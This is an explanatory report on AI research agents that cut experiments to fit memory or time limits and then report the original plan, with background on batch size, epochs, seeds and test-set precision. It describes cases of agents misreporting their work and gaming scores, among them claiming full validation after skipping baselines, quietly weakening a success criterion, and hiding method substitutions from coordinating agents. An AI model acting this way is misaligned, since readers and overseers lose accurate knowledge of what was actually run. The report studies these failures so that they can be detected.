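# Unreported reductions by AI research agents under memory and time limits

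## What an unreported reduction is

An unreported reduction occurs when an AI research agent makes an experiment smaller or a method simpler to fit a memory or time limit, then writes a report that still describes the original plan. An AI research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments through software tools, with little or no human help, and then reports the results. Most such agents work in machine learning and other computational sciences, because the whole experiment can happen on a computer. The computer has a fixed amount of memory, and somebody usually limits how long a job may run. Agents often make reductions when an experiment exceeds one of these limits, and sometimes they don't report them. Human researchers constantly make such reductions too, and their readers expect them to say so in the paper.

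Researchers began to document such cases in some detail in 2026, mostly through case studies and audits of agents' records. No study found so far measures how often memory or time limits, rather than other obstacles, lead to unreported changes.

### From plan to report

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, files and control flow and usually enforces its time limits. In the paper's benchmark of 100 research tasks, the agent starts with a question and an empty workspace. It then plans, reads literature, runs experiments, analyses the results, writes a report and checks that report, without human intervention. One attempt takes about 92 steps on average. The full record of an attempt, with every message, tool call and tool output, is its trajectory. The run record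 is narrower and consists of the code, configuration, logs and output files that show what the computer executed.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, show in more detail how a plan becomes a report. They tried their pipeline on four research ideas. One agent turned an idea into hypotheses, and another turned the hypotheses into plan files with step-by-step tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the plan files, wrote the code and ran it on a cloud computing service. It also kept session logs of what it had done and decided. An evaluation agent reviewed the output, and another agent outlined the paper. Claude Code then wrote the paper section by section from the outline, and humans edited it.

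Other systems split the work further. In AGON (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a "scientist" agent decides what to run and interprets the results, while separate "coder" agents implement the plan and operate the servers. An auditor agent checks the plan, code and results against each other. The agent that writes the paper works from the project's files and a state document that records the argument so far.

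The coding agent reads the plan, and the person who set the task may read it too. The coding agent also reads the logs while it debugs, as does an auditor if the system has one. Everyone else sees only the report. As Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication*, people who never see the code, the logs or the intermediate files often decide from the report alone whether to fund a direction or adopt a method. Even readers who want to check a particular run may not be able to. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of systems release their code, but only 38% release the seeds and traces needed for such a check.

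### Terms, and a constructed example

This report uses several terms from machine learning. The batch size is the number of training examples a model processes before each update of its parameters. A step is one such update. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and researchers compare runs with different seeds to see how much of a result is luck. A baseline is an existing or simpler method that researchers compare with a new one. An ablation is a run with one component removed to see what that component contributes.

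An out-of-memory error occurs when a run needs more memory than the processor has. A timeout occurs when a command, job or session is stopped because it has used up its allotted time.

Smaller batches take less memory, so cutting the batch size is an obvious fix for an out-of-memory error, and some systems do it automatically. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes a 27-day campaign in which a language model read the error trace of each failed experiment, proposed a minimal patch and put the experiment back in the queue. The model made 64 such attempts, of which 52 succeeded the first time. Cutting the batch size after an out-of-memory error was one of the common fixes.

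In this hypothetical example, an agent has to test whether a new way of training an image classifier beats a baseline. The plan calls for 50,000 training images, a batch size of 256, 100 epochs, 5 seeds and 10,000 test images that are not used in training. The first run ends in an out-of-memory error, so the agent lowers the batch size to 32. Training now fits in memory but is far too slow for the time limit, so the agent cuts it to 10 epochs and one seed. The evaluation also times out, and the agent tests on only 500 images. It then copies the description of the experiment from the plan into its report, which therefore mentions none of these reductions.

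| Setting | Plan | Run | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Batch size | 256 | 32 | 256 |
| Epochs | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Seeds | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

The plan has the classifier process 25 million images, counting repeats (50,000 images × 100 epochs × 5 seeds). The run processes 500,000 (50,000 × 10 × 1), or 2% of that. The step count makes the reduction look much smaller because the run also uses a smaller batch size. At the planned batch size of 256, an epoch takes 196 steps, including a partial last batch, so one seed takes 19,600. At batch size 32, an epoch takes 1,563 steps, so the one seed that was run takes 15,630. Somebody who looked only at the number of steps for one seed could conclude that the run was nearly complete.

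### The two tests

A change to an experiment is an unreported reduction if it makes the experiment smaller or its method simpler than planned and passes two tests:

1. The change could affect the conclusion.
2. The change is missing from the report that the reader relies on.

The first test uses the word "could" because it is usually impossible to know whether a cut did change the conclusion. Finding out would require running the full 100 epochs and five seeds, which the agent did not do. Some kinds of cut are likely to change a result much more than others.

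Some repairs fail the first test, and leaving them unreported does little harm. In the example, the agent could have kept an effective batch size of 256 by processing eight batches of 32, adding up their gradients (the gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters) and updating the model once. For many models this technique, called gradient accumulation, gives the same update as one batch of 256, up to rounding. It is then an equivalent repair, meaning that the run fits its limits and the planned computation stays the same. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a system that audits agents while they reproduce published papers. After an out-of-memory error, the system lets the agent accumulate gradients or process fewer examples at once. It forbids shrinking the input images from 256×256 to 64×64 pixels, which would also solve the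 memory problem but would change the experiment.

Some cases are borderline. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on 135 agent-written papers. The typical complaints included a paper that reported 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and one that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Both discrepancies pass the second test. On the first test, using nine seeds instead of ten would barely change an average, unless the missing seed was the one that went badly. The 80 missing epochs matter little unless the model was still improving at epoch 320. Either gap could come from a time limit, a crashed job or careless writing.

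The closest of several related published terms is Yu and colleagues' "silent protocol degradation", in which agents scale down settings such as batch size or epoch count to fit their resource limits and do not mention the change in the final report. This category is broader than unreported reductions in one respect, because it includes obstacles other than memory and time. In their example, an agent could not download the pretrained weights of a text-summarisation model and trained it from scratch. The category is also narrower, because they classify dropped components and unfinished experiments separately. One agent in their study evaluated only one of three required configurations of an image generator, skipped the baseline comparisons and claimed full validation, which also counts as an unreported reduction by the two tests above.

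*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "claim drift" for any unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and its sources, code or experiments, which would include a wrong citation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed. Their paper, *Into the Unknown*, lists "self-directed scope reduction" among the recurring weaknesses of agents, a term that covers cuts whether or not the agent's paper reports them. Their agents had fixed hardware but no overall time limit, so an agent may cut its own work even without a project deadline.

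### Visible in the record, hidden from the reader

The second test concerns only the report, and an agent can be open about a change everywhere else yet leave it out of the report. In the constructed example, the configuration file contains the number 32, the training log ends at epoch 10, and the trajectory probably includes a message explaining why the agent is lowering the batch size. Someone who reads only the report has no reason to look for the change, although anyone with access to these files could find it in minutes.

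In one of Trehan and Chopra's four projects, the agent openly recorded its reduction. The plan was to combine a learned model of an uncertain environment with a planning method called differentiable tree search, and to train both together. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour and ran into the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code then dropped the tree search and rewrote the training script around a simpler, more standard method. It recorded the change as a "new strategy" and argued that the project's core idea had survived. The evaluation agent noted that the name "Stochastic-DTS" no longer fitted the algorithm and asked for transparent documentation of the change. The project ended at the evaluation stage and produced no paper, but a paper that kept the name would have wrongly implied that the method used tree search.

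In another of the four projects, the coding model disclosed the reduction in a note in the code file. It described the program as a quick skeleton of the plan, with the heavy computation switched off by a "fast" option. This is honest towards anyone who opens the file, but someone who reads only a results table would not see it.

In a system with several agents, an unreported reduction can mislead other agents as well as outside readers. Sun and colleagues describe coder agents that meet an obstacle, such as a training loop that times out, and substitute a simpler method without telling the scientist agent. The scientist agent then interprets the results as if they came from the planned method, and the discrepancy stays hidden until someone compares the code with the plan. The report can therefore be wrong even when the agent that wrote it faithfully passed on everything it had read. Sun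 and colleagues present this as a recurring pattern but do not count how often it happened.

### What it is not

Four other things can happen to the same experiment, and a reader may confuse any of them with an unreported reduction.

| Case | In the constructed example |
|---|---|
| Disclosed scale-down | The agent runs the small version and reports batch size 32, 10 epochs, one seed and 500 test images. |
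| Invented result | The agent never tests the classifier and writes an accuracy into the report anyway. |
| Honest bug | The agent means to load all 10,000 test images, but a mistake in its code loads only 500. |
| Gaming of a score | The agent trains on the test images, so the accuracy rises while the classifier gets no better at new ones. |

A disclosed scale-down can be good science, even though it is a weaker test of the hypothesis than planned. Partial disclosure is harder to classify. If the report contains only a remark that limited computing power forced "reduced settings", the reader knows that something changed but not whether it was the number of epochs or the test set. It seems fair to count any part of the reduction that the reader cannot reconstruct as unreported.

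An unreported reduction usually involves a real result with a false description, rather than an invented result. The accuracy in the constructed example was measured in a real run, but its description is false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues distinguish fabricated numbers, which no experiment produced, from misattributed ones, which came from a different experiment, metric or run than the paper states. One of the misattributed numbers in their sample is a single seed's value presented as the mean over three seeds. They also note that a number missing from the agent's files may still be genuine, because the agent may have computed it without saving it.

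A bug differs from a reduction in that nobody chose it. In a third project from Trehan and Chopra, the code passed zeros to the learning algorithm instead of the real rewards, so one part of the model had nothing to learn from. The agent did not do this to save memory or time. The distinction is less clear when an agent notices a bug, leaves it because a proper fix would take too long, and reports that it ran the planned experiment.

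Gaming a score means raising the number without improving what it is supposed to measure. Sun and colleagues report a success rate that rose from zero to 100% because the system had quietly weakened the criterion for success. An act can be both gaming and a reduction. Yu and colleagues observed an agent that had to reproduce a system in which a language model writes answers from retrieved documents. The part that writes the answers failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a lookup of exactly matching strings, which reached the expected scores without any training. This replacement simplified the method and also meant that the score no longer measured what it was supposed to.

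An unreported reduction need not involve an intent to deceive. The two tests concern what the agent ran and what its report contains, so neither depends on the agent's intent. The agent may have lost track of the change, copied its methods paragraph from the plan file, or left the change out to make the work look better. In each case, the report is the same and gives the reader the same mistaken belief about the experiment. Determining which explanation is correct takes evidence about how the change was left out of the report. In the tree-search project, according to Trehan and Chopra, the coding agent treated slow training as an error to fix and recorded the fix in its log.

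## Which repairs change the experiment, and by how much

An agent that lowers the batch size after an out-of-memory error is guessing that the batch caused the error. For a large model that guess is often wrong, and the agent could check it with simple arithmetic before the run. The same arithmetic helps identify which repairs change the experiment.

### Where the memory goes

Training a network takes far more memory than storing it. Large models usually train in mixed precision: the processor does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, and keeps 32-bit copies, at 4 bytes each, where small rounding errors would add up. The most common optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates) is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*,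 counted the bytes:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Parameter, 32-bit copy | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

*ZeRO-Offload* (2021) uses the count of 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. By this count, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 7 × 16 = 112 GB before it processes any examples, but a processor with 80 GB of memory can hold at most 5 billion parameters.

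Batch size affects the memory needed for activations, which this sum leaves out. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes and needs again when it calculates gradients. For a transformer, the architecture of most language models, activation memory grows in proportion to the number of layers, their width, the length of the text and the batch size. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose activations take about 60 GB at a batch size of 32 and a text length of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments). The parameters, gradients and optimizer take another 24 GB, so the total of 84 GB is slightly too large for an 80 GB card. Halving the batch size reduces the total to about 54 GB. The 7-billion-parameter model does not fit even at a batch size of one.

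Mixed precision, another popular remedy, doesn't reduce the 112 GB either. Training entirely in 32-bit numbers takes the same 16 bytes per parameter (4 for the parameter, 4 for the gradient and 8 for Adam). *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure for one of its baselines. Mixed precision saves memory only on activations.

A run can fail with an out-of-memory error even when enough total memory is free, because the free memory can be split into pieces that are each too small for the next request. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw this happen to very large models with over 30% of the memory still free. Temporary buffers also add to memory use. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a single buffer that collects all the gradients in 32-bit form takes 6 GB.

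How often runs hit the memory limit depends heavily on the method used to choose the settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods for tuning the training of a small language model with an 80 GB memory cap. Random settings ran out of memory in 56% of trials. An agent that edited the training code directly ran out of memory in 19% of trials when it used a very small language model, and in 3% to 5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The model being tuned has about 50 million parameters by default, which take only 0.8 GB at 16 bytes each, so at that size a smaller batch is a sensible first repair to try.

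### Where the time goes

A training run takes roughly its number of steps times the seconds per step, plus the time for loading and evaluation. The plan in the previous section's constructed example needs 19,600 steps per seed, or 98,000 for all five seeds. If a step with 256 images takes half a second on a card with enough memory, training takes about 13.6 hours.

The agent's card cannot fit 256 images at once, so the agent cuts the batch to 32. Each epoch now needs about eight times as many steps, but a step does not become eight times faster, because every step has fixed costs and a small batch may leave part of the processor idle. If each step takes 0.2 seconds, the five full runs need 781,500 steps and about 43 hours. Cutting to 10 epochs and one seed reduces this to 52 minutes. In this example the memory repair more than triples the running time, and the agent then makes much more damaging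 cuts to save time.

Whether 43 hours is too long depends on what the limit applies to. A command limit stops a single command that the agent issues through its harness, a job limit stops a program it has submitted to a cluster or cloud service, and a session limit ends its whole attempt. An agent can get past the first two by saving its progress and continuing in a new command or job, but it can't fit 43 hours of computation into a 24-hour session by dividing it up. It would need more processors, for example one for each seed, or a smaller experiment. At the speed of its first hour, Trehan and Chopra's tree-search project would have needed more than 100 hours.

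A job can also fail because its session ends. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that started a set of forecasting models in the background, promised to check the results and ended its turn by asking what to work on next. Nobody was there to answer, so the session ended, the harness killed the job, and the attempt produced no result.

Memory errors usually waste much less time than timeouts. In the tuning study by Ferreira and colleagues, each trial trained for five minutes, while an out-of-memory failure took less than 30 seconds. A job that times out after ten hours has used all of that time, and if it saved nothing along the way, the agent has no results.

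### The repairs, sorted

The table below sorts common repairs by whether they preserve the planned computation. "Yes" means the repair preserves it up to rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and over a long run these differences can grow until two runs differ as much as runs with different seeds.

| Repair | Relieves | Same computation? | Exception or effect |
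|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient accumulation (8 batches of 32 for one of 256) | Memory | Yes | Fails with batch normalization and contrastive losses |
| Activation checkpointing | Memory | Yes | About a third more computation; random operations must repeat exactly |
| Sharding across processors | Memory | Yes | Needs several processors; total batch size must stay fixed |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | Command and job limits | Yes | Requires the complete training state |
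| Smaller batch | Memory | No | Noisier gradients, more updates, possibly a wrong learning rate |
| Fewer epochs | Time | No | Undertraining; rankings of methods can reverse |
| Less training data | Time | No | More overfitting; rankings become less reliable |
| Lower resolution | Memory and time | No | Fine detail disappears; rankings become less reliable |
| Smaller model | Memory and time | No | Gains may shrink or vanish at the planned size |
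| Fewer seeds | Time | No | Luck becomes hard to separate from a real effect |
| Fewer test examples | Time | No | The measured score becomes less precise |
| Dropped component or simpler method | Memory and time | No | The result belongs to another method |

### Repairs that keep the computation the same

Gradient accumulation works because an average of 256 numbers equals the average of eight averages of 32. It saves memory because the program frees the activations after each batch of 32. The training script in Ferreira and colleagues' study has separate settings for the batch size on the device and the total batch size, so an agent can lower the first to fit the memory without changing the second.

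The program has to divide the summed gradients by eight before it updates the parameters. If it doesn't, a simple optimizer takes steps eight times too long. With text, the micro-batches (the small batches that make up the large one) may contain different numbers of tokens. If one contains 100 tokens and another 300, averaging within each and then averaging the two results makes a token in the first count three times as much as a token in the second.

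The identity also holds only if each example's gradient is independent of the other examples in its batch. Batch normalization, which many image classifiers use, breaks this condition. It rescales activations using their mean and variance over the current batch, so with accumulation it computes eight sets of statistics from 32 images each, instead of one set from 256. The mean over 32 images is about 2.8 times (the square root of 8) as noisy as the mean over 256. Rajbhandari and colleagues mention that batch normalization is also difficult to combine with micro-batches when a model is split across processors by layer. If the classifier in the constructed example uses batch normalization, gradient accumulation is close to the plan but not the same.

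Contrastive losses break the condition more badly. They train a model to match each item with its partner, such as a photo with its caption, and use the other items in the batch as wrong answers. Each photo is compared with 255 wrong captions in a batch of 256, but only 31 in a batch of 32. Accumulating gradients over eight batches of 32 does not restore the missing comparisons, so each update uses 7,936 wrong pairs, 12% of the planned 65,280. The loss values are not comparable either, because a model that guesses at random has a loss of about 5.5 with 256 candidates and 3.5 with 32. A program can avoid the problem by first computing compact representations for all 256 items and then computing the gradients in pieces, but ordinary gradient accumulation does not do this.

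Activation checkpointing also reduces the memory used by activations. The program keeps only some of them and recomputes the others when it needs them for the gradients. For the GPT-2 example, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that this cuts activation memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB, with 33% more computation. The full batch of 32 would then fit on the 80 GB card with room to spare. If the network uses dropout, which switches off random parts of it during training, the recomputation must switch off the same parts as the first pass. Otherwise, the gradient is computed for a different network from the one that produced the output. Common training libraries handle this, but custom code may not.

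Neither technique helps the 7-billion-parameter model, whose problem is the 112 GB, but sharding does. Ordinary training on several processors keeps a full copy of everything on each one. ZeRO, introduced by Rajbhandari and colleagues, divides the optimizer's averages, the gradients and finally the parameters among the processors, which exchange pieces as they need them. A model with 7.5 billion parameters takes 120 GB on each processor without sharding. Dividing everything among four processors reduces this to 30 GB each, and dividing it among 64 reduces it to 1.9 GB. Dividing the parameters as well raises communication by about half, which may slow training, but the method does not alter the optimization. It is still easy to change the experiment by mistake. If each processor keeps 32 examples when training moves from one processor to four, the total batch grows from 32 to 128.

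*ZeRO-Offload* points out that sharding requires several processors with enough combined memory. An agent often has only one processor, but it can move part of the training state to the computer's main memory, which is larger and slower to access. In earlier systems of this kind, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues, the transfers could take up to half of the training time. A less demanding option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights of a pretrained model and trains small added modules. Marek and colleagues estimate that LoRA needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter, or 14 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model, but note that it often does worse than training all the weights. Because LoRA is a different method, a report that describes only "fine-tuning" leaves out an important change to the experiment.

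Resuming from a checkpoint is the main equivalent repair for time limits. The checkpoint must contain the parameters, Adam's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the shuffled data. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and most schedules raise it at the start of training and lower it towards the end. If an agent saves only the parameters, the next job restarts the schedule, and a model that was nearly finished gets large updates again. This change is easy to miss because the epoch counter can still reach 100.

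### What a smaller batch does

Cutting the batch from 256 to 32 without accumulation makes each gradient about 2.8 times as noisy, because it averages over an eighth as many examples, and gives the model eight updates for every one in the plan. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, moves the parameters directly along the gradient, so eight steps at an eighth of the learning rate cover about the same distance as one planned step. This is why a common rule is to shrink the learning rate in proportion to the batch. An agent that changes only the batch size leaves the learning rate eight times too high by this rule. Training may become unstable, or it may turn out fine if the planned rate was cautious.

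A common rule for Adam scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Marek and colleagues tested it on a language model with 30 million parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. The rule predicts that the best learning rate rises by a factor of 32 between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, but they found a factor of about 3. An agent that follows the rule correctly can therefore still end up with a poor learning rate.

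Another setting turned out to matter more. Adam's average of the squared gradient fades at a rate called beta2. At a typical value of 0.95, a gradient's influence halves after about 13.5 steps, which is around 3,500 examples at batch size 256 but only 430 at batch size 32. The average has a much shorter memory in terms of data, although nobody touched the setting. Marek and colleagues propose keeping this half-life constant in tokens, with the formula

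new beta2 = old beta2 ^ (new batch size / old batch size)

which gives 0.95^(1/8), or about 0.994, for the cut from 256 to 32. To test the rule, they repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. With beta2 rescaled and no other tuning, the small batches did as well as the large ones.

Marek and colleagues also find, more broadly, that small batches perform as well as large ones or better for the same amount of computation, if the settings are right. They advise most people against gradient accumulation, which they consider wasteful, because they want the best model for a given budget. It is still the equivalent repair for a researcher who has planned a comparison at batch size 256 and wants to run that comparison. The evidence from Marek and colleagues comes from language models that train on a limited amount of data and stop long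 before they converge. They say that image models trained for many epochs may behave differently, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a classifier trained for 100 epochs.

When a study compares methods, the batch size can affect the outcome even if every run trains well. Marek and colleagues found that the gap between optimizers grows with batch size. At small batches, plain SGD came close to Adam and to the newer optimizer Muon. An agent that cuts the batch to save memory while testing a new optimizer may therefore miss an advantage that would appear at the larger batch size.

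Something like this may already have happened between two groups of human researchers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that Muon beat Mars, a variant of Adam that reduces gradient noise. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to batch size. They used at least 400,000 tokens per batch on 128 processors, while the other group's most carefully tuned experiments used 20,000 or 100,000, apparently on one to eight graphics cards, where small batches make more sense. Small batches produce noisier gradients, so Mars has more noise to reduce. If they are right, the hardware partly determined which optimizer looked better, even though both groups ran proper experiments.

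### Shorter training and reversed rankings

Cutting training from 100 epochs to 10 usually lowers a model's accuracy. Researchers often accept this when comparing methods because they assume that every method suffers about equally and the ranking stays the same. Wen and colleagues tested that assumption for optimizers. They tuned 11 of them, including the standard AdamW (a version of Adam), on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and varied the amount of training data from one to eight times a common reference amount of about 20 tokens per parameter.

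The optimizer that leads at an intermediate checkpoint may finish behind, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once during the last part of training, while the learning rate falls. So if a timeout ends two runs at 60% and the agent compares the last saved checkpoints, it can pick the wrong optimizer even if every number in its table is correct.

An agent can avoid that problem by shortening the learning-rate schedule along with the run. In the constructed example, letting the learning rate fall fully within 10 epochs would give a complete experiment about short training, whereas stopping the 100-epoch schedule at epoch 10 gives a snapshot of an unfinished run. An agent could accurately report either one as "trained for 10 epochs", so the reader may not know which it ran. Even a complete short run can give a different answer from a long one. In Wen and colleagues'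 study, Muon was consistently the best optimizer at the smaller data budgets, but Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times the reference amount of data.

Shrinking the model can also change the result. To reach the same loss as the fastest optimizers, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data at about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. The fastest optimizers therefore saved about 29% of tokens at the smaller size and 9% at the larger. An agent that planned to train the larger model, switched to the smaller one to fit its memory, and reported the gain as if it came from the planned size would overstate the savings about threefold.

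### Some reductions do much less damage than others

A large cut in computation does not always spoil a comparison. Automated searches for good network designs have to rank thousands of candidates, too many to train fully, so Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2020) studied such cuts in *EcoNAS*. They randomly generated 50 image classifiers and trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. The full setting used 600 epochs, all the training images, 32×32 pixels and 36 channels in the first layers (channels determine how wide the network is). They then reduced these four quantities in many combinations and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full setting.

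Their measure was the Spearman coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. For K networks it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (K × (K² − 1))

In one unreliable setting, the network that ranked 10th was 31st after full training, so an agent that kept the top ten there would have included a network from the bottom half.

More epochs made the rankings more reliable, with the largest improvement between 30 and 60. More data also helped. For the same number of training steps, using all the images worked better than using half of them for twice as many epochs. Lower resolution usually made the rankings less reliable, but narrower networks, surprisingly, made them more reliable. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because narrower networks overfit less, meaning that they learn fewer quirks of the training images that do not carry over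 to new ones.

The setting they recommended used 8 channels, 8×8 pixels, all the images and 60 epochs. By their rough formula, it needed about 1/256 of the computation per epoch, yet it preserved the order of the networks better than milder-looking shortcuts in two earlier search systems, which kept the full resolution but trained for only 20 or 25 epochs. The amount of computation an agent saved is therefore a poor guide to the harm it did. However, these results cover only the order of the networks, for one dataset and one family of networks. The accuracies at 8×8 pixels are weak evidence of the accuracies at 32×32.

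Zhou and colleagues also knew how reliable their reduced setting was because they had trained all 50 networks in full and could compare the results. An agent that reduces an experiment mid-run normally can't make that comparison.

### When the baseline gets the larger cut

A reduction harms a comparison more when it applies to only one of the methods being compared. An agent short of time may try twenty sets of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for its new method but run the baseline once with default values. The comparison is then unfair even if every run is free of errors.

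In the worst case, a whole published improvement can come from tuning that the baseline didn't get. Many papers on new optimizers compared them with AdamW under a training recipe that goes back to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that, for a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW about twice as fast, which is the speedup several of the new optimizers had claimed. None of the alternatives they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

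Agents produce weak baselines too. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that compared a simple, interpretable model with an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, at forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the LSTM had hardly learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review of the work, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract opened with the 22.4% figure. In another attempt, an agent gave a tree-based model the recent values of the quantity to predict and withheld them from the LSTM, which then did about eight times worse. Fei and colleagues do not trace either case to a memory or time limit, but a baseline that had run out of training time would look much like the first LSTM, and a reader couldn't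 tell them apart from the results table.

An agent that makes the same cut to both methods can still bias the comparison. If a new method learns quickly and then levels off while the baseline improves slowly for 100 epochs, stopping both at epoch 10 favours the new method.

### Fewer seeds

Running one seed instead of five weakens the conclusions the result can support, though it does not change how any single model trains.

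Suppose a classifier's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the new method is truly 0.5 points better. If the variation is normally distributed, the worse method scores higher about 24% of the time with one seed each, and about 6% of the time when each method's accuracy is averaged over five seeds. One seed also provides no estimate of the variation, so the agent cannot work out how likely the comparison is to be wrong.

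Real results can depend this much on the seed. Ferreira and colleagues ran each of their tuning methods with three seeds and scored each run by its best language model's bits per byte, where lower is better. A classical method called CMA-ES averaged 0.9785, slightly worse than the 0.9768 of another classical method, TPE. But the CMA-ES seeds ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829, and the worst of them was behind the 0.9814 average of an agent that used a mid-sized language model to edit the code directly. Someone who ran CMA-ES only once could therefore have ranked it ahead of TPE or behind the agent.

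### A smaller test set

The cut from 10,000 test images to 500 leaves the trained model untouched and affects only the measurement. That makes it the easiest reduction to quantify. If a classifier is right with probability p and the test uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, for the full test set of 10,000 images, and 1.8 points for 500 images. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 79% to 81% for the full set and from 76.5% to 83.5% for 500 images, but a reader who sees only "80.0%" in a table can't tell which interval applies.

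The precision of a comparison between two classifiers depends on how often one is right and the other wrong, since images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If this happens on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points with 10,000 images and 1.4 with 500. A real improvement of one point is clear with 10,000 images but hard to distinguish from noise with 500, where one point is five images.

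More seeds do not solve this problem if all of them use the same 500 images. Averaging over seeds may reduce the variation from training, but if the test images are unusually easy or hard, they are so for every seed. The formula also assumes that the agent drew the 500 at random. If the files are sorted by class and the agent takes the first 500, it may test only airplanes, and the standard error does not account for that bias.

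A disclosed cut to the test set is relatively harmless because a reader who knows the number of images can work out the uncertainty in a minute. Readers have no similar way to calculate the effect of the missing 90 epochs.

### A dropped component

If an agent removes part of a method because it is too slow or takes too much memory, the result is no longer about that method. In the tree-search project, for example, the agent removed the tree search, so no score from the remaining system could show whether tree search helped. The run doesn't count as an ablation either, because there is no run with tree search to compare it with. Training for longer or adding seeds would only give a more precise measurement of the system without tree search.

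The same goes for a baseline the agent dropped or a condition it never ran. The remaining numbers may all be correct, but the comparison meant to support the conclusion is missing.

### Disclosed cuts and a wrong conclusion

An agent can make several reductions in one run, report all of them, and still draw a conclusion that the run does not support. This happened in AutoResearchEval, the 100-task benchmark of Fei and colleagues, when an agent running on the language model MiniMax-M3 worked on a robotics task. It had to estimate from an image how a robot should grasp objects in a bin, including the position and rotation of the grasp. The agent planned a fairly heavy image-processing network, then ran it without a graphics processor and on a much smaller budget than the work needed.

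| | Source paper | Agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 4056×3040 pixels | 64×64 pixels |
| Training | 139 epochs | 12 epochs |
| Successful picks | 82–91% | 0% |

A 64×64 image has about 1/3,000 as many pixels as a 4056×3040 one. The agent also used a tiny version of the main network and lacked the paper's real annotated data. Its system failed in all 50 test bins. The points it was supposed to locate on the objects were off by 41 mm on average, against a target of under 10 mm, and had collapsed towards the centre of each region. The rotation was off by 109 degrees. Random guesses would be off by about 126 degrees on average, so the network had learned almost nothing about orientation.

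The agent concluded that the hypothesis was "falsified in its strong form". It also listed the resolution, the data, the shorter training and the smaller network as reasons for the gap between its results and the paper's. This was not an unreported reduction by the two tests in the previous section, because readers of the agent's account could see exactly what it had cut.

With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate of this particular system is very likely below 6%, so the small number of test bins doesn't explain the failure. But the run assumed both that the method works and that 64×64 pixels and 12 epochs are enough to make it work. The failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. The second is much more likely to be false, because it was doubtful from the start and the source paper reports a success rate of over 80%.

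Fei and colleagues classify the case as a misjudgement of feasibility. They think the agent should have matched at least the resolution and the number of epochs, or limited its claim to what the budget could support. It could have done the second without more computation, by writing that a small network, trained for 12 epochs on 64×64 images, did not learn to grasp. Instead, it reported all the information a reader needed to reject its conclusion but stated the conclusion anyway.

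## What agents do when memory or time runs out

When a run stalls or crashes, an agent has to find the cause before it can fix the problem. If the cause is a bug, a leftover process on the graphics card or a misread clock, the agent may wrongly attribute the failure to the method and replace a method that would have worked. Most of the detailed case studies start with a slow run, but memory failures also occur. In the 27-day campaign described earlier, a common response to an out-of-memory error was to use a smaller batch.

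### The tree-search project

Trehan and Chopra call their tree-search project WM-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiment and evaluated its output. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the code. These models date from 2025 and have since had several successors.

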